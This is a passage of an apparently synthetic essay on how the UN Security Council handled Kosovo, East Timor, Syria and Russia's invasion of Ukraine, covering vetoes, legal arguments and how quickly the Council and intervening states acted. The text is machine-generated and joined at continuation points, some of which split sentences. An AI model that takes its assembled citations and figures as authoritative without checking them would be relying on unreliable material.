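Two days later, Russia proposed a draft resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus and India, that called the bombing a threat to international peace and demanded that it stop. Only China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for it. The twelve votes against came from five NATO members and Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. Miller (1999), in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, reported that the size of the defeat surprised many diplomats.

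The draft resolution demanding that NATO stop bombing fell six votes short of the nine it needed. India's representative complained afterwards of three vetoes, but Canada's representative corrected him, saying there had been none, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). If the draft had received nine votes, the United States, Britain or France could still have vetoed it. The Council could therefore neither authorize the bombing nor order NATO to stop.

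The Council could act again only once the war was ending. Yugoslavia accepted peace terms on 3 June, and on 10 June the Council adopted resolution 1244 by 14 votes, with China abstaining. The resolution authorized an international security force, with NATO at its core, to use "all necessary means" and placed Kosovo under UN administration. It neither approved nor condemned the bombing.

### The legal arguments

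NATO's critics had the simpler case. NATO had no authorization from the Council and could not plead self-defence, since Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member. Article 53 of the Charter also forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorization. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that it was choosing between law and lawlessness. China's argument that Kosovo was an internal Yugoslav matter was weaker, because the Council had found a threat to peace there six months earlier and China had not vetoed the finding.

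The governments that defended the bombing gave different reasons. Van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, argued that it "followed directly from resolution 1203" and Yugoslavia's refusal to comply. France also relied on the Council's earlier demands. Britain called the bombing "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe", which implies an exception that the Charter does not mention. Slovenia, which would have preferred authorization, pointed out that the Charter gives the Council primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and that the Council had kept silent when regional organizations used force elsewhere.

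The Netherlands read too much into resolution 1203, which did not authorize NATO to use "all necessary means". Also, if states could treat an unmet demand as permission to attack, a permanent member that opposed force would have to veto the demand as well. The Council would then lose many of the early resolutions on which it can agree.

Britain was more open about the lack of authorization, but many states rejected the exception its argument relied on. In April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, declared that a right of humanitarian intervention had no legal basis in the Charter.

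A state could vote against the Russian draft of 26 March, which condemned NATO, without agreeing that the bombing was lawful. Malaysia's ambassador said that force should be a last resort and should have the Council's approval, but he voted against the draft because it ignored what Yugoslav forces were doing in Kosovo. Some defenders of the campaign therefore go too far when they treat the vote as approval after the fact.

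No court settled whether the bombing was legal. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice in April 1999. The court struck out two of the cases that June and dismissed the other eight in 2004, all for lack of jurisdiction.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

The best-known judgment on the campaign came in 2000 from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel initiated by Sweden's prime minister. It found the bombing illegal, because the Council had not approved it beforehand, but legitimate, because diplomatic options had run out. The commission did not mean to encourage similar campaigns. RFE/RL reported that it drew from Kosovo "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" and asked for the law to be clarified.

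Taken strictly, the verdict leaves the prohibition in place but treats the intervening states' reasons for breaking the law as something like mitigation. This has an advantage over Britain's position, because a state that admits to breaking a rule does less damage to it than one that claims the rule never applied. But mitigation needs a judge to weigh it, and here there was none; NATO's nineteen governments decided for themselves that they had exhausted diplomacy.

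That decision was open to dispute. The Rambouillet text would have given NATO personnel free passage throughout Yugoslavia, and critics have argued that no government would have signed it. On 26 March the American representative, Peter Burleigh, told the Council that NATO had tried every peaceful option and that the fighting had already displaced more than 250,000 people. Later in the same debate, Lavrov said Russia was ready for an urgent meeting of foreign ministers if the bombing stopped. Both could be right, since whether diplomacy had been exhausted depends partly on what each side was willing to offer.

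The commission saw the danger and proposed tests for future cases. The suffering should be severe, the aim should be to protect the victims, and the method should be likely to end the suffering quickly. A group of states should act rather than one alone, and neither the Council nor the International Court should have condemned the operation. A permanent member can always pass the part about the Council by vetoing its own condemnation. The other tests are more useful, but the states that want to intervene would still be the first, and perhaps the only, ones to apply them.

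Other governments can use the same justification with much weaker evidence. When Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008, it claimed self-defence and also said it was stopping a genocide in South Ossetia. An inquiry commissioned by the European Union later found the genocide allegation unsubstantiated.

NATO had a stronger case than that. Seven governments outside the alliance had voted with it, and most of the refugees could go home within weeks of the war's end. But the campaign did poorly on the third test. The commission estimated that about 863,000 people fled or were expelled from Kosovo, most of them after the bombing started. It concluded that the air strikes had created conditions that made the expulsions feasible, but had not provoked them. NATO got its aircraft into action quickly by going around the Council, but it had no troops in Kosovo to protect anyone until day 80.

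### East Timor: eight days to consent

East Timor was a Portuguese colony until Indonesia invaded in 1975 and annexed it, a step the UN never recognized. In January 1999 Indonesia's new president, B. J. Habibie, offered the East Timorese a choice between autonomy within Indonesia and separation from it. Under agreements signed on 5 May, the UN would run the vote and Indonesia would keep order.

There was already good reason to doubt the second part. In *East Timor 1999*, a report for the UN human rights office, Robinson (2003) describes how pro-Indonesian militias, working with the army, killed at least 30 people at a church in Liquica on 6 April and at least 12 at a house in Dili, the capital, on 17 April. Negotiators in New York were then finishing the agreements. But Indonesia repeatedly refused foreign peacekeepers, and insisting on them might have deprived the East Timorese of their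 vote. The United Nations Mission in East Timor (UNAMET) arrived without combat troops.

On 30 August, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy. After the UN announced the result on 4 September, militias and Indonesian soldiers began burning towns and forcing people onto trucks and ships.

The Council decided almost at once to send diplomats from five of its members, Namibia, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, to see what was happening. They were in Jakarta by 8 September. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, told them that the country would not consider foreign troops until its parliament had dealt with the result of the vote. Habibie repeated this on 9 September. General Wiranto, the defence minister and head of the armed forces, assured the visitors that martial law would restore order. While he was speaking, news arrived of violence against the UNAMET compound.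 In New York that day, the UN Security Council's *Press Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1999) still called on Indonesia to protect the mission.

Wiranto went with the Security Council mission to Dili on 11 September. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Mission to Jakarta and Dili* (1999), he seemed unprepared for the scale of the destruction. When the mission told him that militiamen were trying to loot vehicles at the UN compound, his staff apparently assured him that all was normal. By the end of the day his views had changed. On 12 September Habibie announced that Indonesia would "unconditionally" accept an international force.

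The mission thought that seeing Dili may have helped to change the government's policy, but it did not claim that this was the only cause. The United States had suspended military cooperation on 9 September. The International Monetary Fund, whose loans Indonesia needed after the Asian financial crisis, had put off a visit to Jakarta. Foreign ministers of Pacific countries, gathered in Auckland for a summit, said they were willing to help a force with a UN mandate. Annan spoke to Habibie throughout the week, and at a meeting of the UN Security Council (1999) on 11 September he said that those who had ordered the crimes must answer for them. It is impossible to say which of these pressures mattered most. Indonesia was unusually exposed to all of them because its economy was weak and its president had offered the vote himself.

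The Council authorized the force three days after Habibie agreed to it. It met at 2:12 a.m. on 15 September, adopted resolution 1264 unanimously and adjourned 43 minutes later (United Nations, 1999). The resolution found a threat to peace, invoked Chapter VII and authorized the force to take "all necessary measures". Indonesia's consent removed the objection about sovereignty that China had raised over Kosovo. Under Chapter VII, the troops' legal right to fight the militias did not depend on Indonesia's continued goodwill.

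Getting Indonesia's consent also meant leaving it responsible for security under the resolution. Human Rights Watch objected that the Indonesian army could keep a major role, according to IPS's *UN Force Approved, but Some Problems Remain* (1999). The army left quickly and was down to about 1,200 personnel by 4 October, though UN staff saw departing soldiers set fire to buildings.

### Troops at short notice

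The search for troops began well before Indonesia agreed to admit them. On 6 September, Annan asked Prime Minister John Howard whether Australia would lead a force. Howard agreed and offered 2,000 soldiers at 48 to 72 hours' notice.

He could do so because seven months earlier, on 9 February, the Australian cabinet had ordered a second army brigade to be ready to deploy within 28 days, as The Border Mail's *Australia intervenes in East Timor drama* recounts. The armed forces also chartered a fast catamaran ferry in March, and from May they planned for an evacuation of foreigners. New Zealand, another early contributor, had also been preparing for months, according to its Office of the Auditor-General.

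None of this was a plan for the operation that took place. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, found that formal planning for the multinational force began only on 8 September, twelve days before the landing. No government policy had required the armed forces to be able to lead a coalition, and they kept the force supplied partly by improvising. Fuel, for example, came ashore from tankers carried on barges. The auditors thought the earlier planning had still improved the planners' skills and given them useful information. Having soldiers ready seems to have mattered more than having the right plan.

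The planners never prepared to enter East Timor without Indonesia's agreement. If Habibie had kept refusing, the Council would have had no Australian force to authorize.

The first troops of the International Force in East Timor (INTERFET) landed on 20 September, five days after the vote. Dili is a short flight from Darwin, in northern Australia, so the force did not face the long airlift that Kuperman calculated for Rwanda. It also did not have to wait for a UN budget, because the participating states paid their own costs and a trust fund helped the poorer ones. It grew to more than 11,000 personnel from 23 countries, about half of them Australian, and handed over to UN peacekeepers in February 2000.

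### What the violence had already done

This was very fast by the Council's standards, but the campaign against the East Timorese was faster. On 11 September, the day before Habibie gave way, UNAMET reported that the entire urban population of Dili had fled or been forced out and that looters had emptied nearly every building. Militiamen and soldiers had already massacred people at a church in Suai on 6 September and at the police station in Maliana on 8 September.

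Robinson estimates that they destroyed or made uninhabitable about 70 percent of all buildings in the three weeks after the ballot, almost exactly as long as INTERFET took to arrive. About 400,000 people, roughly half the population, left their homes, and more than 250,000 ended up in Indonesian West Timor or on neighboring islands. An early UN assessment put the number displaced at over 500,000. Robinson estimates that about 900 people were killed between the ballot and the end of October, out of 1,200 to 1,500 for the year.

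Some of those deaths came after the landing. An Indonesian battalion killed civilians on 20 and 21 September, and on 25 September militiamen murdered a group of clergy near Los Palos, in the east. Two weeks after it arrived, INTERFET had deployed only in Dili and Baucau and had a presence in two other places, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation in East Timor* (1999). Militias were still active throughout the territory.

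## Syria, 2011 to 2025: repeated vetoes and a few agreements

Protests against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, began in mid-March 2011, and his forces fired on the protesters. The civil war that followed lasted nearly 14 years and killed at least 580,000 people, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Unlike Indonesia, which had given way over East Timor within days, Assad held out for years. His ally Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023, and China joined it on ten of them. The Council still reached two substantial agreements, one to destroy Syria's chemical weapons and one to deliver aid without Assad's permission.

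### Three vetoes in ten months

On 26 April 2011, about six weeks after the protests began, the Council discussed the crackdown for the first time. A Western attempt to agree on a statement failed the next day, as RFE/RL reported in *Security Council Fails To Agree On Syria Statement*. Russia's deputy ambassador said the violence did not threaten international security, a view that would have ruled out any use of Chapter VII if the Council had accepted it.

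By June 2011, supporters of a resolution condemning the government had the nine votes they needed, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012). But Russia and China considered the violence an internal matter, and nobody called a vote. The Council settled for a presidential statement on 3 August, four and a half months into the crisis. Lebanon, Syria's neighbor and then an elected member, let the statement pass but dissociated itself from it.

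Britain then circulated a draft that would have frozen the assets of Assad and other leaders, banned them from traveling and stopped arms sales to Syria. The sponsors dropped these sanctions during the talks. The version they put to a vote on 4 October would only have had the Council review the situation after 30 days and consider its options, including non-military measures under Article 41. It got the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. The British ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, put the number of civilians killed at almost 3,000, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011).

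The second draft had more support. In January 2012 the Arab League proposed that Assad hand power to his deputy, and Morocco submitted a draft to the Council backing the plan. The draft contained no sanctions and stated that nothing in it authorized military action under Article 42. On 4 February Russia and China vetoed it, while all thirteen other members, including India and South Africa, voted for it. In the debate, Lyall Grant said the death toll had reached about 6,000, according to the United Nations' summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012).

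In the spring the Council briefly agreed. Kofi Annan, the former Secretary-General and now the UN and Arab League envoy for Syria, drew up a six-point plan for a ceasefire, access for aid workers and political talks. The Council set a deadline of 12 April for both sides to stop fighting. On 14 April it unanimously adopted resolution 2042, which sent 30 unarmed observers. A week later, resolution 2043 created a mission of up to 300 observers for 90 days. The Council could act within two days of the truce because both sides had nominally accepted it and the observers threatened neither of them.

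The observers could report truce violations but not stop them. Their commander, General Robert Mood, suspended their work on 16 June, eight weeks after the Council created the mission, because attackers were targeting them. In July, Western members proposed renewing the mission under Chapter VII and threatened sanctions if government forces did not stop using heavy weapons in towns within ten days. Russia circulated a rival draft with no penalty but did not put it to a vote. On 19 July the Western draft received eleven votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. Pakistan and South Africa, which had supported the February text, abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012) records that Britain now spoke of more than 14,000 civilian deaths and France of more than 17,000. The next day the Council gave the mission a final 30 days. Annan announced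 his resignation on 2 August.

### Libya as a warning

Russia's main argument was about Libya. In 2011, with Russia and China abstaining, the Council had authorized force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO went on bombing while rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, told the Council in October that the demand for a ceasefire in Libya had turned into a civil war, and the arms embargo into a naval blockade. He feared that NATO would treat Libya as a model. CBS News reported that Brazil, India and South Africa also thought NATO had misused the Libya resolution. South Africa's ambassador complained that the sponsors of the October draft had refused to include wording against military intervention.

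Churkin also objected that the drafts blamed the government and were too lenient toward armed opposition groups, and he warned that Assad's fall could destabilize the whole region. China relied on the principle of non-interference in a state's internal affairs. Its ambassador, Li Baodong, argued that sanctions could make the crisis worse and that the Council should not push through a text while its members were "seriously divided".

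Western ambassadors replied that none of the drafts authorized force. Lyall Grant pointed out that the October text referred to Article 41 to show that any further steps would be non-military. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the comparison with Libya a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Assad.

The Western reading of the texts was correct, since a threat of sanctions does not permit an air campaign. But Russia had reason to be wary, because the Netherlands had defended the bombing of Yugoslavia by citing a resolution that did not authorize force. Russia could reasonably ask for a written exclusion of force. The February draft contained one, and Russia and China vetoed it anyway. Russia was also selling weapons to Assad and had a naval facility on the Syrian coast. Libya explains the October vote fairly well, but the February veto protected Assad from an Arab plan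 for him to step aside.

### Few volunteers

The three drafts might not have ended the killing even if the Council had adopted them. The strongest threatened sanctions, but none asked for troops, and no government was offering to send an army into Syria. The Council had also lacked governments willing to send troops to Rwanda.

The veto did, however, prevent a mandatory arms embargo, which would have made Russia's deliveries to Assad illegal. Governments may also have seen little point in preparing a force that they expected Russia to block. Their reluctance was real, but nobody can say how much of it would have remained without the veto.

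A better test came in August 2013, when President Barack Obama threatened to use force. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs outside Damascus. Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". On 28 August, Britain showed the other permanent members a draft resolution authorizing force to protect Syrians from chemical weapons. Russia opposed it, and Britain never put it to a vote.

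The next day the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion that supported military action in principle. On 31 August Obama said he would ask Congress to approve strikes, and early counts made approval look very doubtful, as Horner recounts in *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*. Both governments had been prepared to act without the Council, so their own legislatures were a greater obstacle that week than the Russian veto.

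### Thirty-seven days after Ghouta

| Date in 2013 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 0 | Sarin attack on Ghouta |
| 31 August | 10 | Obama turns to Congress |
| 9 September | 19 | Russia proposes international control of Syria's chemical weapons |
| 14 September | 24 | The United States and Russia agree on a framework in Geneva |
| 26 September | 36 | Diplomats report agreement among the permanent members on a text |
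| 27 September | 37 | The Council unanimously adopts resolution 2118 |

For the first 19 days, no proposal was acceptable to both Russia and the United States. Then, at a press conference in London, a journalist asked John Kerry, the American secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but "he isn't about to do it". Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, took up the idea the same day.

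Both sides needed a deal because Assad faced a possible American attack and Obama faced a possible defeat in Congress. Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva on 12 September and agreed two days later on a framework for destroying the weapons by mid-2014.

The Council had little part in this. On 10 September, France had announced a draft under Chapter VII that would also have referred crimes in Syria to the International Criminal Court. But the talks that mattered were in Geneva, and according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2013), some elected members feared that Russia and the United States would hand them a finished text to approve. Guatemala's foreign minister said after the vote that he would have preferred a greater role in drafting the resolution.

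Negotiators spent the remaining 13 days on technical arrangements and enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, had to approve a destruction plan, and its 41-member executive council did so only hours before the Security Council voted. The harder argument was about Chapter VII. Western governments wanted penalties for a breach, but Russia would not accept automatic ones.

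The Moscow Times' *Deal Done on Syria Resolution, UN Diplomats Say* (2013) reported the agreement on 26 September. The draft language, which Opinio Juris published in *P-5 Approved Draft Language of Security Council Resolution on Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), said that if Syria did not comply, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII". The clause named no measures, so the Council would have to vote again to choose them, as Al Arabiya's *U.N. resolution orders destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013) noted, and Russia could veto its choice.

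The wording let the two ministers describe the resolution differently. Kerry told the Council that non-compliance would lead to action under Chapter VII. Lavrov said that the Council had not adopted the text under that chapter, and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proven", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). Leaving the penalty open made agreement possible in September 2013. Russia and China vetoed sanctions for chemical attacks when Western members proposed them in February 2017.

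### What resolution 2118 removed

Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. The last of those due for removal left the country by ship on 23 June 2014, nine months after the vote and during a civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed that year, and the 27 production facilities Syria declared, have since been destroyed.

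Assad did not declare his whole chemical weapons program. Over the following decade inspectors raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved only seven. After his fall in December 2024 they learned of more than 100 sites that might have been part of the program, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 they reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports that some of the bombs were of the type used in chemical attacks on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

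In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, argues that these finds prove deliberate fraud. The OPCW more cautiously describes the declaration as neither accurate nor complete. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August 2026, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. A first missile was destroyed in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

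The agreement also left Syria with chlorine, which has many civilian uses, and Syrian forces went on dropping it as a weapon. In March 2015 the Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in resolution 2209, with only Venezuela abstaining. Security Council Report (2015) found that members privately admitted the text created no new obligations and was unlikely to have much effect. Resolution 2118 also did nothing about bombs and shells, which killed far more people than gas. More than 100,000 Syrians had died by the time the Council adopted that resolution.

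### Aid without permission

The second agreement was about food and medicine. Assad's government was keeping aid from areas that its opponents held, and the UN's lawyers believed that UN agencies needed the government's consent to enter from neighboring countries. In April 2014 a group of international lawyers argued in an open letter that a government may not withhold consent arbitrarily, but the UN still waited for the Council. On 14 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2165, which allowed aid convoys to use four border crossings, two from Turkey and one each from Iraq and Jordan, without the Syrian government's consent, as long as they notified it. UN monitors would check that the trucks carried only aid. The first convoy crossed ten days later.

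Russia could accept this because the resolution authorized no force and expired after 180 days. The time limit then gave Russia growing control over the operation, because any permanent member could stop the convoys by vetoing the renewal, without needing a majority to cancel the permission. Russia argued that aid should go through Damascus, out of respect for Syrian sovereignty. Western governments replied that Assad would divert it or withhold it from his opponents. After vetoes in December 2019 and July 2020, the Council reduced the number of authorized crossings to two and then to one.

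When an earthquake struck northwestern Syria and southern Turkey on 6 February 2023, only one authorized crossing was left for UN aid. The first UN convoy reached the northwest through it three days later. On 13 February Assad agreed to open two more crossings, while the Council was still discussing whether to authorize them. That July Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal of the authorization, and its own six-month draft got only two votes. Syria then gave the UN permission to use the main crossing, so the convoys again depended on the government's consent.

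### Fifteen more vetoes

After the three vetoes of 2011 and 2012, UN voting records show fifteen more drafts on Syria that failed because of a veto.

| Subject | Drafts | Dates | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the International Criminal Court | 1 | 22 May 2014 | Russia, China |
| Bombing and truces in Aleppo | 2 | 8 October and 5 December 2016 | Russia; China on the second |
| Chemical weapons: inquiries and sanctions | 6 | 28 February, 12 April, 24 October, 16 and 17 November 2017; 10 April 2018 | Russia; China on the first |
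| Ceasefire in Idlib | 1 | 19 September 2019 | Russia, China |
| Cross-border aid | 5 | 20 December 2019; 7 and 10 July 2020; 8 July 2022; 11 July 2023 | Russia; China on the first three |

Russia and China together cast 28 vetoes on the 18 drafts. There are more vetoes than drafts because two members can veto the same text (UK government, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council*, 2015).

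Some of these vetoes did more damage than the first three, because they blocked action that only the Council could take or that was already under way. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could investigate crimes there only if the Council asked it to. Russian aircraft fought on Assad's side from September 2015, and in October 2016 Russia vetoed a demand to end the bombing of Aleppo, in which it was taking part. The UN human rights office estimated that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war.

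The vetoes on chemical weapons ended an inquiry that Russia had helped to create. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. Two days later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia called their work unprofessional and vetoed two more extensions in November.

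### Ways around the Council

Other UN members found that they could gather evidence without the Council. On 21 December 2016, sixteen days after the second Aleppo veto, the General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, for resolution 71/248. The resolution created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which collects evidence of crimes in Syria and prepares files for courts that have jurisdiction. The IIIM cannot arrest or try anyone. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers but could not veto the resolution.

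In June 2018, seven months after Russia ended the joint inquiry, the OPCW's member states took a similar step by authorizing the organization's own staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah and for one on Douma, a town near Damascus. The Assembly and the OPCW could do much of the investigative work that the Council had blocked, but neither could order sanctions or compel a suspect to appear in court.

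Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack of 4 April 2017, the United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles from ships at the air base from which, it said, the attacking aircraft had taken off. On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons. The Council had not authorized the strikes, as it had not authorized those over Kosovo, and Britain argued that they fell under an exception for humanitarian intervention. Russia proposed a draft resolution condemning the 2018 strikes, which received three votes, the same number as its 1999 draft on Kosovo.

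The strikes were fast because the missiles were already within range and the governments wanted only a brief operation. The strikes did little to protect Syrians from the wider war, and the first strike did not deter the attack on Douma a year later.

### Attempts to restrain the veto

The deadlock over Syria also led to proposals for voluntary limits on the veto. In October 2013 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that the permanent members agree not to use it in cases of mass atrocities. If at least 50 states asked, the Secretary-General would determine whether such crimes were taking place. The proposal made an exception for cases involving a permanent member's vital national interests. In 2015 France and Mexico launched a declaration on the idea, which more than 100 states have since supported.

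The same year, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group (ACT), an alliance of small and medium-sized states, published a code of conduct for all present and future Council members, elected or permanent. States that sign it pledge not to vote against a credible draft resolution intended to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have signed.

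Both proposals avoid amending the Charter, but they are not legally binding. France supports both and Britain has signed the ACT code, but both countries had already stopped using their vetoes. China, Russia and the United States, whose participation matters most, have joined neither. Fourteen of the 18 vetoed drafts on Syria failed after the two texts appeared.

The wording of both the French proposal and the ACT code is also open to dispute. Under the French proposal, Russia could have called Assad's survival a vital interest. The ACT code depends on what counts as a "credible" draft. In October 2023 France and Britain, both signatories of the code, voted against a Russian draft calling for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza because it did not condemn Hamas. Their votes did not count as vetoes, since the draft had only five votes in favor, but they show that even signatories can find a reason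 to vote no. The General Assembly's debates after each veto also leave the decision to the permanent member.

### Agreement after Assad

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus on 8 December 2024, and Assad fled to Russia. The Council then became fairly united on Syria, which had divided it for more than a decade. Russia no longer had a government there to protect, and it wanted to keep its military bases under the new one.

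The change showed in March 2025, when fighters killed hundreds of civilians on the Syrian coast, most of them from Assad's Alawite minority. The Council condemned the violence in a presidential statement on 14 March, eight days after it broke out, whereas a presidential statement in 2011 had taken four and a half months. The Council agreed on another statement in August, after fighting in the southern province of Suweida, and its members visited Syria in December, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) recounts.

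The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, was on the UN sanctions list for links to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. On 6 November 2025 the Council removed him and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the list in resolution 2799. The United States wrote the text, and fourteen members voted for it, including Russia, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). China abstained because it was worried about foreign fighters in Syria, some of them Uyghur militants from its own territory. The Council has since also lifted sanctions on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, although Jusoor's *Consensus or Fragmentation?* (2026) cautions that the consensus may not last.

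## Ukraine, 2022 to 2025: when a permanent member is the attacker

After using its veto to protect an ally in Syria, Russia used it in February 2022 to protect its own invasion of Ukraine. The Council had ample warning and moved quickly. It discussed the danger more than three weeks before the attack, was in session when President Vladimir Putin announced it, and within two days voted on a draft resolution, which Russia vetoed.

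| Date in 2022 | Day | At the UN | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | −3 | The Council holds an emergency night meeting | Russia recognizes two breakaway regions; first American sanctions |
| 23 February (24 in Kyiv) | 0 | The Council is meeting when Putin speaks | The invasion begins |
| 25 February | 1 | Russia vetoes a draft resolution (11–1–3) | The United States announces sanctions on Putin |
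| 26 February | 2 | Sponsors put a referral to the General Assembly in blue | Western governments announce a freeze on Russia's reserves; Germany agrees to send arms |
| 27 February | 3 | The Council adopts resolution 2623 (11–1–3) | The European Union agrees to pay for arms |
| 28 February | 4 | The General Assembly meets | The reserve freeze takes effect |
| 2 March | 6 | The Assembly demands withdrawal (141–5–35) | The International Criminal Court's prosecutor opens an investigation |

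### In session when the invasion began

By late January 2022 Russia had massed troops on Ukraine's border. Russia opposed a public meeting about the buildup, saying it had not threatened to invade, and forced a vote on whether to hold one. It could not veto the agenda, and the meeting went ahead on 31 January after ten members voted in favor, China and Russia voted against, and three abstained. According to Security Council Report, some members called the buildup a possible threat to peace, but nobody proposed a specific way for the Council to help settle the dispute.

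On 21 February Putin recognized the independence of Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists had held territory since 2014. Security Council Report notes that Ukraine asked for a meeting in response, with the support of six Council members. The Council met at nine that night. Russia held the presidency for February, so its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, chaired the meeting.

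Nebenzia chaired the Council again two nights later, when it met at 9:32 p.m. at Ukraine's request. Secretary-General António Guterres admitted that he had not believed anything serious would happen, and appealed to Putin to stop his troops. While ambassadors were still urging restraint, Putin announced a "special military operation" on television. Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, told Nebenzia that most of his prepared speech was now useless and that Russia should give up the Council presidency, according to the United Nations' *Russian Federation Announces 'Special Military Operation' in Ukraine as Security Council Meets*.

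The Council's rules let a president step aside when a question directly concerns the president's own country, but they leave the decision to the president, and Nebenzia stayed. The presidency gave Russia some control over who could speak, and Russia apparently turned down requests from Latvia and Poland to take part. It did not use the presidency to delay the meetings or the vote.

The United States and Albania, the joint penholders on Ukraine, circulated a draft on the morning of 24 February and brought it to a vote the next afternoon, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) records. An early version invoked Chapter VII and found that Russia had committed acts of aggression, though it contained no sanctions and authorized no force. China preferred a text under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement. The sponsors removed the reference to Chapter VII and the finding of aggression, and changed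 "condemned" to "deplored". Under the final text, the Council would still have decided that Russia must stop using force and withdraw all its troops.

The sponsors had rewritten the draft to isolate Russia, since they could not hope to win its consent, and the changes seem to have persuaded China to abstain. India and the United Arab Emirates also abstained, the other eleven members voted in favor, and only Russia voted against. The Emirati ambassador called the result a foregone conclusion, and Brazil's said that even a different text would not have let the Council do its job, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. On 30 September, Russia vetoed a second draft, which would have condemned the referendums it had organized in occupied parts of Ukraine.

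### Why Russia could vote

According to Security Council Report, a Council member must abstain from voting only when it is a party to a dispute and the decision falls under Chapter VI or a related provision on regional settlement.

*Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* argues that the draft of 25 February arguably fell under Chapter VI, and that members could have made clear that Russia had no right to veto it. Removing the reference to Chapter VII for China's sake strengthened this argument. But Russia could have answered that the draft went well beyond proposing a way to settle a dispute, because it ordered Russia to withdraw its army. The Charter also does not define a "dispute", and lawyers disagree about how it differs from a "situation", to which the duty to abstain does not apply.

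No member objected to Russia voting before the vote took place. Norway's ambassador, Mona Juul, said afterward that Russia should have abstained. If a member had objected beforehand, the Council's president, Russian ambassador Vasily Nebenzia, would have ruled on the objection. The other members could have tried to overrule him, but Russia would probably have claimed a veto over that decision as well.

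Eight years earlier, the members had not challenged Russia's vote in a clearer case. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that declared the planned referendum in Crimea invalid and urged "the peaceful resolution of this dispute", which placed the text under Chapter VI. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, report that no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. The other permanent members had a reason not to object, because they could one day be parties to a dispute themselves. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* described abstention as obligatory in theory but voluntary in recent practice.

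If Russia had abstained, the Council would have deplored the invasion and told Russia to leave. The Council would have needed a second resolution, under Chapter VII, to enforce that demand, and Russia could lawfully have vetoed it. Russia's veto also protects its UN membership. Kyslytsya reminded the Council that the Charter allows the UN to expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but the General Assembly can do so only if the Council recommends it.

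### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly gave itself a way around such deadlocks in 1950. The Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Council that August and could again veto resolutions on the Korean War. The United States and its allies had a large majority in the Assembly, which on 3 November adopted resolution 377 (V), "Uniting for Peace". The procedure has five steps:

1. The permanent members disagree, and the Council therefore fails to act on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression.
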